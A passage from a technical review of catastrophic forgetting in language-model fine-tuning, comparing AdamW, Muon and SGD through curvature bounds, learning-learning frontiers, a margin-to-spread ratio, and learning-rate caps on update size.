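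Assumption 4 is also stronger than the measurements support. For an Adam-trained model, it requires the 1-norm of the old inputs to stay within a constant factor of the 2-norm at any layer width. The effective number of active entries would then stay roughly fixed as models grow. The GPT-2 experiments show sparser inputs at one model size, so they cannot show this scaling. For a Muon-trained model, the assumption requires the largest entry to hold a fixed share of the squared length while the remaining entries stay dense, and $s$ does not measure this. Liu and colleagues call the assumption "slightly strong".

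### Gradients, large updates and interacting layers

The curvature bounds and Liu and colleagues' theory share three further approximations. The first is that the gradient of the old loss is zero after pretraining. Language-model pretraining usually stops after a planned number of tokens, when the loss may still be falling. A small remaining gradient can matter most where the curvature is low. If the loss in the two-weight example also has a slope of 0.1 along the second weight, the update $(0, 0.1)$ changes it by 0.01, which is 200 times the curvature term. This change can raise or lower the loss, as in the one-layer model when the old answer is imperfect. Weight decay also produces nonzero gradients, because training then balances the slope of the old loss against the pull toward zero. Adding $\|g\|_2\|\Delta\theta\|_2$ to the curvature bound covers the worst case.

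The zero-gradient approximation was fairly accurate in Peng and colleagues' experiments. An estimate from the gradient alone captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement, while the second-order estimate followed the actual rise in old-task loss, especially early in new-task training. The networks were smaller than current language models, and Peng and colleagues assume in their analysis that training on the old task has reached a minimum.

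The second-order estimate becomes less reliable as the update grows, because the curvature changes along the way. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that for large displacements the approximation "can be arbitrarily bad". An exact version of the bound keeps the gradient term and replaces $\lambda_{\max}$ with the largest curvature anywhere on the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. But checking that curvature requires old data and measurements at many points, and these can still miss a sharp region between the points. Assumption 3 has a similar limit for the new task. It treats the loss as linear, and a linear loss decreases indefinitely, so the theorem describes the start of fine-tuning and cannot be used to determine where training should stop.

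Treating layers separately ignores the blocks of the Hessian that connect them. Nayak and colleagues cite measurements on transformers in which these blocks were about a tenth as large as the blocks within layers. Each one is small, but their number grows quickly with the number of layers. Suppose 32 matrices each contribute one unit to $\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$ on their own, and each of the 992 blocks between them adds 0.1. Those blocks then contribute 99 units, about three times as much as the matrices do separately. The contributions of these blocks largely cancel if they have mixed signs.

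If no curvature is negative, the full quadratic term for $K$ matrices is at most $K$ times the sum of the separate terms. Adding up the separate contributions of 32 matrices can therefore underestimate the second-order forgetting by a factor of at most 32.

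## Choosing the fine-tuning optimizer

The laboratory that builds a base model picks the pretraining optimizer, and usually a different developer adapts the model and picks the fine-tuning optimizer. If the options are AdamW and Muon, there are four combinations, two matched and two mismatched. The theory in the previous section favors the matched combinations, up to constant factors. The experiments below test this with full fine-tuning.

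The first evidence that switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning hurts performance came from *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Jingyuan Liu and colleagues, 2025), the report on Moonshot's Moonlight model. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues of *Optimizer-Model Consistency*.) According to Qu and colleagues, models in the report did worse whether they switched from AdamW to Muon or from Muon to AdamW. But switching did not always hurt. *MuonAll* (2025), a paper on a Muon variant for fine-tuning, notes that in the same report Muon performed on par with AdamW on a public pretrained model.

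### How well a mismatched optimizer learns the new task

Qu and colleagues repeated the test under controlled conditions. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter models on about 11 billion tokens of web text, one with Adam and one with Muon, and adjusted the training so that both had similar general scores. They then fine-tuned each model with both optimizers on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the best learning rate for each combination. The table shows the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) after fine-tuning, divided by the model's perplexity before fine-tuning. Lower ratios are better.

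| Fine-tuning optimizer | Adam-pretrained model | Muon-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | **0.710** | 0.739 |
| Muon | 0.719 | **0.716** |

The matched optimizer did better in both columns. Because the models were fine-tuned on WikiText-2, these figures measure how well they learned the new task, not how much they forgot. The differences are modest. Fine-tuning with the matched optimizer lowered the loss by about 0.34. With the mismatched optimizer, the final loss was 0.013 higher on the Adam-pretrained model and 0.032 higher on the Muon-pretrained one, which is about 4 percent and 9 percent of that improvement.

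Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned three public models: the language models T5-Base and Llama 2-7B, and the image classifier CLIP. Llama 2 and CLIP were pretrained with Adam, and T5 with Adafactor, a memory-saving variant of Adam. The scores are percent accuracy on the new task, except for code, where they are the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model and new task | Adam | Muon |
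|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, language understanding (average of 5 tasks) | 89.14 | 88.77 |
| Llama 2-7B, maths | 61.66 | 57.37 |
| Llama 2-7B, code | 35.57 | 34.35 |
| Llama 2-7B, commonsense reasoning | 67.52 | 67.57 |
| CLIP, image classification (average of 6 tasks) | 86.55 | 86.05 |

Only the maths gap is large compared with the variation between repeated runs. The code gap of 1.2 points is about the size of that variation, and there is no gap on commonsense reasoning. A more accurate method of equalizing the singular values raised Muon's maths score only to 57.90, so the approximation error in the standard Newton–Schulz iteration explains little of the difference. Qu and colleagues leave open why a mismatch lowers scores on some tasks but not others.

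### Forgetting after training on maths

Qu and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the maths-tuned Llama models on five sets of commonsense and science questions. Average accuracy fell from 63.5 percent before fine-tuning to 56.8 percent with Adam and 55.4 percent with Muon. Muon also scored worse on maths, so greater learning does not explain its extra forgetting.

The mismatch accounted for only about a sixth of Muon's loss. Muon lost 8.1 points and Adam, the matched optimizer, lost 6.7, so switching would have avoided 1.4 points. On the easier of two sets of science questions, accuracy fell by about 17 points with either optimizer. The two differed most on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, where Adam lost 3.9 points and Muon 6.7. The more accurate version of Muon caused the most forgetting, with an average of 54.1 percent.

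These averages leave out tests on which full fine-tuning caused hardly any forgetting, so they overstate the typical loss across all abilities. They also compare one checkpoint per optimizer, trained at the learning rate that was best for maths, rather than each optimizer's whole frontier.

### Frontiers for AdamW, Muon and SGD

Liu and colleagues did measure frontiers, using the two GPT-2-small models they had pretrained on 8 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model on maths problems, general instructions and code. For every optimizer, they tried four or five learning rates and evaluated checkpoints during and at the end of each run. They measured forgetting by the loss on held-out pretraining text. The matched optimizer had the better frontier for both base models on all three tasks.

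The result also held for Llama 2-7B after one pass through a set of maths problems, measured by benchmark accuracy instead of loss. AdamW had a better frontier than the other optimizers. This experiment tested only a model pretrained with AdamW, because Liu and colleagues found no open Muon-pretrained model of a suitable size.

Their third optimizer was SGD, plain gradient descent on random batches of examples, here with momentum. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot far more than AdamW or Muon at the same level of learning. Liu and colleagues rescaled each SGD step so that its typical entry was as large as in a Muon step, so larger steps cannot explain the extra forgetting. The one-example model cannot explain it either, because gradient descent and Muon reach the same correction in that model. With many examples, SGD moves mostly along the few directions where the gradient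 is strong. Peng and colleagues found that new-task updates in deep networks tend to fall on the old task's sharpest directions, so this concentration may be why SGD forgets more.

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning optimizers on 60-million-parameter models tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. AdamW's frontier was better than Muon's on AdamW-pretrained models at every pretraining budget they tried. On Muon-pretrained models, the two frontiers were close, and neither was consistently better.

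The two studies therefore agree about AdamW-pretrained models but disagree about Muon-pretrained ones, where Liu and colleagues found a clear advantage for Muon. The studies differ in model size, task and learning-rate search. Neighboring learning rates in Liu and colleagues' grids differ by up to a factor of three, so part of the gap between two of their frontiers could depend on which rates they tested.

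### Fine-tuning on broad instruction data

A model is especially likely to lose old abilities when it is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, such as maths problems alone. Developers of general-purpose assistants instead use large mixtures of conversations, maths, code and other material. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* that a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers matters much less with such mixtures.

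They pretrained seven 1.2-billion-parameter models on 24 billion tokens each, about 20 per parameter. Each training step used either Muon or AdamW, chosen at random, and the probability of choosing Muon ranged from 0 to 1 across the models. They then fine-tuned each model seven times on a public instruction mixture, varying the probability of Muon over the same range, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

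This grid separates a general advantage of one optimizer from an advantage of matching. If $X_{ij}$ is the score with pretraining mixture $i$ and fine-tuning mixture $j$, the interaction is

$$\gamma_{ij} = X_{ij} - \bar X_{i\cdot} - \bar X_{\cdot j} + \mu,$$

where $\bar X_{i\cdot}$ is the average for the pretraining mixture, $\bar X_{\cdot j}$ the average for the fine-tuning mixture, and $\mu$ the average of the whole grid. A benefit from matching would appear as positive values wherever the two mixtures are the same. The value was −0.2 points for AdamW followed by AdamW and +0.2 for Muon followed by Muon, about the size of the noise. The choice of fine-tuning optimizer mattered more in itself. Scores rose steadily with the share of Muon steps in fine-tuning, by 1.6 points from one end of the range to the other.

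Zhao and colleagues also pretrained two models on eight times as much data, one with each optimizer. The average benchmark scores after fine-tuning were as follows.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | AdamW fine-tuning | Muon fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-pretrained | 20 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon-pretrained | 20 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW-pretrained | 160 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon-pretrained | 160 | 24.7 | 27.6 |

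When the base models were pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, Muon fine-tuning helped both by similar amounts (1.4 and 1.8 points). At 160 tokens per parameter, it added 2.9 points to the Muon-pretrained model and nothing to the AdamW-pretrained one. That difference far exceeds the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was at most 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the fine-tuning optimizer largely without regard to the pretraining optimizer. The results at 160 tokens per parameter support this advice less than the seven-by-seven grid does, and the grid covers only the smaller pretraining budget.

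Loss on the old task followed a different pattern from the benchmark scores. The next table shows how much the loss on pretraining text rose after instruction tuning, for the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Base model | AdamW fine-tuning | Muon fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW-pretrained | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Muon-pretrained | 0.36 | 0.38 |

On the AdamW-pretrained model, Muon caused about 50% more forgetting than AdamW. On the Muon-pretrained model, the two were almost equal. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a benefit of matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining optimizer for both kinds of model. That is true in the sense of the interaction formula, because Muon generally forgot more than AdamW but the gap was smaller on the Muon-pretrained model. However, choosing Muon over AdamW to fine-tune that model would not reduce old-task loss. The result resembles Li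 and colleagues' finding that only AdamW-pretrained models are sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning optimizer. All four figures come from the same learning rate, so they do not compare the optimizers at equal learning on the new task.

Fine-tuning the AdamW-pretrained model with Muon caused the most forgetting of the mismatched runs, but the resulting model still scored higher on the benchmarks than its matched counterpart. This can happen because the benchmarks measure skills that are also covered by the instruction data, whereas the old-task loss covers everything in the pretraining text. Someone who needs only the benchmarked skills can ignore much of the forgetting.

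Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned six larger Llama and Qwen models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on the same mixture. All six had been pretrained with AdamW. Muon had a higher benchmark average than AdamW on five of them. Its lead was 3 points on Llama 2-7B and less than 1 point on the Qwen models, where most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Qu and colleagues had found Muon 4 points behind in maths on Llama 2-7B, but after fine-tuning on the broad mixture it was 2 points ahead on the same maths benchmark. The training data therefore seem to matter more here than the base model.

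In one experiment, the mismatched optimizer even preserved an old skill better than the matched one. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which was pretrained with AdamW, on four datasets and tested it on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions such as length limits. For every dataset, the model fine-tuned with Muon scored higher than the one fine-tuned with AdamW, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They connect this with flatness, because the loss on the new data had lower curvature in the region Muon reached. IFEval tests only one old skill, and it doesn't measure the loss on pretraining text.

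Zhao and colleagues found little difference between AdamW and Muon in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts maths problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. With the learning rate tuned for each optimizer, the two reached similar maths scores on the researchers' own 1.2-billion-parameter models and on two Qwen3 models. The loss on pretraining text rose by at most 0.04, and any difference between the optimizers was within the noise.

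### Using Muon for both stages

Using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning can still work poorly for a particular task. Liu and colleagues compared Muon in both stages with AdamW in both stages. Before fine-tuning, their Muon-pretrained GPT-2 had a lower loss than the AdamW model on both pretraining text (2.974 against 3.010) and the maths data (3.200 against 3.510). After fine-tuning, the Muon model had a much better frontier on general instructions and a slightly better one on code, but a slightly worse one on maths. Fine-tuning with Muon had therefore lost the model's initial advantage of 0.31 in maths loss.

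Liu and colleagues suspected that Muon memorizes individual examples before it has learned the patterns they share. Muon takes full-sized steps even in weak gradient directions, and those steps may improve the fit to only a few examples. This could hurt most on a small dataset for a reasoning skill, where the shared patterns matter more and there are fewer examples to learn them from.

They tested the idea with 40 million tokens of web text, cut into blocks of 1,024 tokens. They shuffled the tokens in about half of the blocks, which destroyed the grammar and meaning, so a model could reproduce those blocks only by memorizing them. After training, they gave each model 128 tokens from a block and checked whether the next eight tokens it generated matched the original exactly.

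| Optimizer | Exact matches, normal text | Exact matches, shuffled text | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Muon reproduced the most shuffled text and the least normal text, and it began to memorize shuffled blocks earlier in training. This supports the claim that Muon learns by rote more quickly. The evidence that it is worse at learning patterns is weaker, because the normal passages also came from the training data. A model could complete them from memory, so the test does not measure performance on new text. SGD reproduced the most normal text, but it did not achieve a good frontier in fine-tuning.

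In Liu and colleagues' frontiers for teaching maths to a Muon-pretrained model, Muon still did better than AdamW, so the experiment does not justify switching to AdamW in that case. They describe this as a dilemma because the matched optimizer gives a Muon-pretrained model its best tradeoff, but that tradeoff can be no better than the one an AdamW-pretrained model would have offered.

### The crossover with pretraining data

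Anyone choosing or training a base model also needs to know which pretraining optimizer gives the better starting point. Li and colleagues tested this with nearly 600 pretraining runs, followed by the 29,000 fine-tuning runs mentioned earlier. Their models had 30 to 600 million parameters and were pretrained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens. Each fine-tuning run used 20 million tokens from one of four datasets: school maths, university-level maths, general instructions or music. They allowed either fine-tuning optimizer for the Muon-pretrained models but used AdamW for the AdamW-pretrained ones, because they had found it worked better for those models.

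Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. Muon-pretrained models also had the better learning–forgetting frontier when there was little pretraining data, but beyond a certain amount of data the AdamW-pretrained models were better after fine-tuning. The table shows the smallest number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which this reversal happened.

| Model size | School maths (GSM8K) | University maths (StackMathQA) | Instructions (Alpaca) | Music (MusicPile) |
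|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 80 | 320 | 160 | 640 |
| 60M | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100M | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 300M | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 600M | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the crossover comes at fewer tokens per parameter as models grow, but the total number of tokens at the crossover shows no consistent trend with model size. Across the whole table, it ranges from 2.4 to 19.2 billion. For university maths, it is 9.6 billion for the smallest model and 6 billion for the largest. Each token budget was twice the one before, so the exact crossover could be as low as half the value in the table.

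The reversal is easier to understand if we split old-task loss after fine-tuning into the loss before fine-tuning and the increase that fine-tuning caused. In an invented example, if Muon's loss starts 0.10 below AdamW's but rises by 0.06 more, it ends 0.04 lower. If it starts only 0.05 below and rises by 0.08 more, it ends 0.03 higher. At a fixed 40 tokens per parameter and with equal learning on the university maths data, Li and colleagues found that Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank and its extra forgetting increased as models grew.

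The reversal probably does not depend on one particular training recipe. It also appeared when they chose the pretraining learning rate for the best frontier after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. It largely persisted when they used two standard protections against forgetting, mixing pretraining text into the new data and penalizing changes to weights important for the old task. With these protections, the crossover for 60-million-parameter models moved from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter on two of the datasets.

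In other experiments, Muon-pretrained models still did better on the new task, even when fine-tuned with Adam. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models of 124 and 354 million parameters on at least 40 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned all of them with Adam. The Muon-pretrained models reached lower perplexity than the Adam-pretrained ones on three instruction datasets. Ruan and colleagues measured only the new task, so their result does not contradict a reversal in the combined frontier.

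Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the crossover. Their models, with 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion training tokens, lie far beyond every entry in the table, yet the Muon-pretrained model scored higher after instruction tuning with either optimizer. Its lead in pretraining loss had also grown with more data, from 0.048 to 0.064. Part of the disagreement may arise because benchmark scores do not measure old-task loss. The instruction mixture is also broader than Li and colleagues' datasets, and Li and colleagues do not expect the reversal on every dataset, since fine-tuning on text close to the pretraining data amounts to more pretraining. But among Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Muon-pretrained one also forgot less. Settling the matter would require measuring full frontiers for models the size of the 1.2-billion-parameter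 ones.

### The margin-to-spread ratio

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues look at how securely a base model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. For each next token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Let $h$ be the correct token's logit minus the average of the wrong ones, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the wrong logits. The margin-to-spread ratio is

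$$\rho = \frac{h}{\kappa}.$$

Suppose model A gives the correct token a logit of 6 and four wrong tokens logits of 2, 2, −2 and −2. The wrong logits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the correct token's margin over the average is 6 and the ratio of margin to standard deviation is 3. If model B gives the correct token 5 and the wrong ones 1, 1, −1 and −1, its ratio is 5. Model B has a higher ratio despite its smaller margin because its wrong logits vary less.

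The ratio gives a guarantee against random disturbances. Pick a wrong token at random. The correct token leads it by $h$ on average, with variance $\kappa^2$. Independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every logit leaves the average lead unchanged and adds $2\sigma^2$ to the variance. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with mean $h > 0$ and variance $V$ is zero or negative with probability at most $V/(V + h^2)$. The expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is therefore at least

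$$\frac{h^2}{h^2 + \kappa^2 + 2\sigma^2} = \frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2 + 1 + 2\sigma^2/\kappa^2}.$$

If the noise is as large as each model's spread, the guarantee is 75 percent for model A and 89 percent for model B. But if the noise is 2 for both, the guarantee is 75 percent for A and 74 percent for B. A higher ratio therefore means a stronger guarantee only if the noise scales with the spread. The guarantee also applies to the share of wrong tokens, so in a vocabulary of 100,000, up to 1,000 wrong tokens could overtake the right one even with a guarantee of 99 percent.

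In Li and colleagues' language models, the ratio followed the same pattern as the frontiers. It was higher for Muon-pretrained models at small data budgets and for AdamW-pretrained models at large ones. Li and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of 72 models and measured how much noise it took to raise the loss by a fixed amount. The rank correlation between this tolerance and the ratio was 0.83.

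In the same noise experiment, AdamW-pretrained models tolerated more noise than Muon-pretrained ones at every size and data budget, including the small budgets where Muon had the higher ratio. The ratio is therefore a good guide to which checkpoints are robust in general, but it can rank the two optimizers in the wrong order. The noise results suggest a simpler explanation that doesn't require a reversal in robustness: Muon-pretrained models are always more fragile, and increasingly so with more data, but at small budgets their lower starting loss offsets this.

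### One step of training in a linear memory

Li and colleagues also proved a theorem about how the ratio changes with the amount of data in a linear memory, a single $d \times d$ matrix $W$ that stores $N$ facts. Each fact pairs a key $u_i$ with a value $v_i$, both random vectors with independent normal entries. Given key $u_i$, the memory assigns value $v_j$ the logit $v_j^\top W u_i$. The data budget is $\gamma = N/d$, the number of facts per dimension.

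Training starts at $W = 0$ and takes one step. Up to scale, which does not affect the ratio, gradient descent gives $W = G$ and idealized Muon gives $W = UV^\top$, where

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^N (v_k - \bar v)\,u_k^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

and $\bar v$ is the average value vector. (This $G$ points downhill, so it has the opposite sign to the gradient.) The average margin over all facts is $\langle W, G\rangle/(N-1)$. For gradient descent this is the squared Frobenius norm of $G$ over $N-1$, and for Muon it is the sum of the singular values over $N-1$.

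The spread for Muon is about $\sqrt d$, which is the Frobenius norm of $UV^\top$. For gradient descent, the squared spread is about $d^3(\gamma + 2)$. Of this, $\gamma d^3$ is the squared Frobenius norm of $G$. The extra $2d^3$ arises because $G$ contains the very facts whose keys and values enter each logit. Dividing margin by spread gives, for large $\gamma$ and much larger $d$,

$$\rho_{\text{GD}} \approx (1 - 1/\gamma)\,\sqrt{d/\gamma}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Muon}} \approx \frac{8}{3\pi}\,(1 - 0.1/\gamma)\,\sqrt{d/\gamma}.$$

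The first ratio divided by the second is about $\frac{3\pi}{8}\left(1 - \frac{9}{10\gamma}\right)$. This quotient rises toward $3\pi/8$ (about 1.18) as the data budget grows, so gradient descent eventually has the higher ratio. In simulations with $d = 512$, the quotient rose from 0.53 at $\gamma = 1/4$ to 1.16 at $\gamma = 64$, passing 1 near $\gamma = 5$.

The large-budget result holds because gradient descent, by definition, gives the largest first-order fall in the loss per unit of Frobenius norm. The margin-to-spread ratio measures this fall when there are many facts, because the spread is then close to the Frobenius norm of $W$. On a large matrix with independent normal entries, Muon achieves $8/(3\pi)$, or about 85 percent, of gradient descent's ratio.

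The same reasoning shows why the theorem does not extend to AdamW. From a zero start, AdamW's first step is a SignGD step, which achieves $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 80 percent, of gradient descent's value on such a matrix. Muon achieves 85 percent, so SignGD should approach about 0.94 of Muon's ratio and never overtake it. Consistent with this, SignGD gained on Muon in Li and colleagues' simulation as the budget grew, but reached only 0.93 of Muon's ratio at $\gamma = 64$. The theorem explains the direction of the trend in language models, but it proves the reversal only for gradient descent, which was not used to train any of those models.

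The trend persisted with longer training. After 10,000 steps, gradient descent overtook Muon at $\gamma \approx 4$ in the smallest memory ($d = 64$) and at $\gamma \approx 10$ in the largest ($d = 512$). The crossover therefore came at more facts per dimension in larger memories, but at fewer tokens per parameter in larger language models. The two trends agree if we count facts per parameter instead. A memory has $d^2$ parameters, so the crossover falls from about 0.06 facts per parameter in the smallest memory to about 0.02 in the largest.

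### Which optimizer to use on each kind of base model

For a model pretrained with AdamW, AdamW is the best-supported choice for fine-tuning on a narrow task. It had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in both studies that measured this frontier, and it forgot less in Qu and colleagues' maths experiment. Muon is a reasonable alternative when the same kind of model is fine-tuned on a broad instruction mixture. It matched or slightly exceeded AdamW on benchmarks for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but it caused more forgetting of pretraining text in the one experiment that measured both. A developer who needs abilities outside the instruction data should therefore stay with AdamW or test those abilities directly.

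Muon is the better default for a Muon-pretrained model, though this is less certain. Models tuned with Muon learned more in Qu and colleagues' test and in Zhao and colleagues' instruction tuning, and had better frontiers on GPT-2. AdamW did about as well in Li and colleagues' comparison and in Zhao and colleagues' measurements of old-task loss, so it is worth trying if Muon is inconvenient to run. SGD is hard to recommend for either kind of model because it caused much more forgetting, though only Liu and colleagues tested it.

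A lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning, so choosing between two base models requires a separate test. The most direct test is to fine-tune both on the intended data at several learning rates and compare their frontiers.

For Muon-pretrained models, all of this advice rests on experiments with small models. The largest in the 2026 experiments has 1.2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning optimizers on models with 60 million. Kimi K2 is hundreds of times larger than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and was pretrained on roughly 80 times as many tokens as the most heavily trained model in these comparisons. For AdamW-pretrained models, the frontiers extend to 7 billion parameters, but only on a single maths dataset.

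## Setting the learning rate and the total size of the update

To second order, forgetting is half the squared length of the fine-tuning update times the curvature of the old-task loss in the update's direction. Once a developer has picked an optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps most directly control the length. The curvature depends largely on pretraining, including the learning rates used there.

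### How step sizes cap the correction

The correction is the sum of all the steps. If step $t$ has learning rate $\eta_t$ and direction $S_t$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\Delta\| \le \sum_t \eta_t\,\|S_t\|$$

in any norm. A SignGD direction has max norm 1, so the max norm of the correction is at most $\sum_t \eta_t$. An idealized Muon direction has spectral norm 1, so the spectral norm of the correction is at most $c\sum_t \eta_t$, where $c$ is the shape factor of the implementation. SignGD reaches its cap if the gradient of even one weight keeps the same sign throughout the run. Muon reaches its cap if the steps keep stretching one input direction toward the same output direction.

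Fine-tuning runs often raise the learning rate linearly during a short warmup and then lower it to zero along half a cosine wave. The rate averages half its peak in both phases, so over $T$ steps with peak rate $\eta$ the learning rates sum to about $\eta T/2$, half the sum for a constant rate of $\eta$.

Adam can exceed the SignGD cap. Under its common settings, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each step to about $7.3\eta$ per weight, which makes the strict cap 7.3 times higher. To stay at that limit, a weight's gradient would have to grow by 11 percent at every step, which cannot continue for thousands of steps. Adam usually stays well below the SignGD cap because it takes smaller steps when a weight's recent gradients differ in sign.

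Practical Muon stays closer to its cap. The usual Newton–Schulz polynomial never returns a singular value above about 1.20, so the strict cap is only about 20 percent higher. Momentum does not change this, because Muon equalizes the singular values after averaging the gradients. The cap covers only the matrices that Muon updates, not the embeddings and other weights that Adam updates. With either optimizer, weight decay also pulls the weights toward zero, and the caps do not include this effect.

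### A worked example with Llama 2-7B

Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 100,000 maths examples in batches of 32, for 3,125 steps, without weight decay. Their schedule used warmup and cosine decay, so the learning rates over the run add up to about 1,562 times the peak. Their best peak rate was 0.00001 for Adam and 0.00005 for Muon. For a 4096×4096 matrix, their Muon code multiplies each step by $0.2\sqrt{4096} = 12.8$.

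| | Adam, treated as SignGD | Idealized Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Native norm | Max norm | Spectral norm |
| Largest single step | 0.00001 | 0.00064 |
| Cap on the whole correction | 0.0156 | 1.0 |
| One-layer bound on old-task loss | 8.4 million | 2,048 |

The last row gives the one-layer bound that matches each cap, for an old input whose 4,096 entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. For comparison, if the pretrained weights have a typical size of 0.02 and random signs, each output is typically about 1.28 in size, and setting the entire matrix to zero would cause an old-task loss of about 3,355. The spectral bound for Muon is 61 percent of that loss. The max-norm bound for Adam is 2,500 times that loss, so it rules out almost nothing.

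The max-norm figure is so high because it allows each of the 16.8 million weights to move in the same direction at every step, in the pattern that does the most damage on this old input. If the sign of each weight's step were instead an independent coin flip every time, a typical weight would move by about 0.00034. Each output would change by about 0.022, or 1.7 percent of its typical size, and the old-task loss would be about 1. Real gradients fall between these two cases, so the actual damage could lie anywhere in this wide range.

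Working backward from the caps to a rate that is certain to be safe is just as hard. To guarantee that the typical output on this input changes by no more than 1 percent, a developer could run idealized Muon at its peak rate for only 20 of the 3,125 steps. SignGD could not take even one step, because a single step at a rate of 0.00001 can change an output by 0.04, about three times the limit.

The caps also cannot rank the two optimizers, since they use different norms. In the Frobenius norm, which allows a direct comparison, the two caps are equal. A SignGD step changes each of the 16.8 million weights by 0.00001, so its Frobenius norm is about 0.041. A full-rank Muon step has 4,096 singular values of 0.00064, which gives the same norm. Any difference in how far the two optimizers moved the weights must therefore come from how they used the same cap.

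### How far the weights moved

Qu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their pretrained values in all three of their Llama 2-7B tasks. In the maths runs, the Muon-tuned weights ended up 2.37 times as far away as the Adam-tuned ones, probably because Adam shortens its steps when gradients are noisy, while Muon restores its steps to full length. Each entry below is Muon's distance divided by Adam's.

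| New task | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Muon's Frobenius cap divided by Adam's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.37 | 5.61 | 1.0 |
| Code | 2.44 | 5.93 | 1.0 |
| Commonsense | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

With a more accurate method of equalizing the singular values, the cosine distances rose to 7.36, 6.86 and 0.75 times Adam's. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. For small angles it grows with the square of the angle. The cosine ratios in the table are almost exactly the squares of the Euclidean ones, so the two columns are not independent evidence.

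Qu and colleagues note that Muon moved the weights farthest on the tasks where it did worse than Adam, and they link this to the optimizer mismatch. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. On the commonsense data, the best rates were 0.000008 for Adam and 0.00002 for Muon, which halves Muon's cap relative to Adam's. This accounts for a factor of two in the threefold drop from 2.37 to 0.80. The rest could come from the data or from the mismatch.

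Distance alone also overpredicts the difference in forgetting between Muon and Adam. If the old-task loss had the same curvature along both corrections, Muon's squared distance would imply 5.6 times as much forgetting as Adam's after maths training. On the commonsense and science tests, however, Muon lost 8.1 points and Adam lost 6.7. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to the rise in loss, but the gap between the predicted and measured ratios is wide enough to suggest that Muon's longer correction avoided some of the sharp directions.

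Qu and colleagues' learning-rate sweeps on their own 561-million-parameter models give further evidence that update size matters. Adam's best rate was 0.03 on the Adam-pretrained model but 0.009 on the Muon-pretrained one. Muon's best rate was 0.9 on the Muon-pretrained model and 0.5 on the Adam-pretrained one. The sweep stopped at 0.9, so the true best rate may be higher. Each model needed a lower rate only with the optimizer that had not pretrained it, so neither was simply more fragile. Qu and colleagues infer that a mismatch between optimizers makes pretrained knowledge more sensitive to large updates. The sweeps support this only indirectly, because Qu and colleagues chose the best rates by loss on the new task and did not measure forgetting in the sweeps.

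### Lower rates forget less at the same new-task loss

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compares learning rates at equal new-task loss in models with 6 million parameters. Each model trained on English text to a loss of 3.2, then on Spanish text to the same loss. Models fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English. Each further reduction in the rate helped less, while the number of steps required rose in inverse proportion to the rate.

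The cap on the correction doesn't fully explain that result. If training at a tenth of the learning rate takes ten times as many steps, the sum of the step sizes stays the same, yet forgetting falls. So the size of individual steps matters as well as their total.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same effect in four open models with about 1 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned the models with AdamW on conversations from an Anthropic dataset and tested them on six sets of science and commonsense questions. They held the learning rate constant after a brief warmup to keep the schedule from affecting the comparison. At any given training loss on the conversations, models trained at higher rates scored lower on the questions. On a second, broader instruction dataset, most of the forgetting happened early in training,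 and scores then stayed nearly flat.

They also measured how far the model's internal representations rotated from those of the pretrained model. At equal training loss, higher learning rates caused more rotation. To find out why, they examined points along individual steps during the first 100 steps of training. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss fell more and more slowly as the step got longer.

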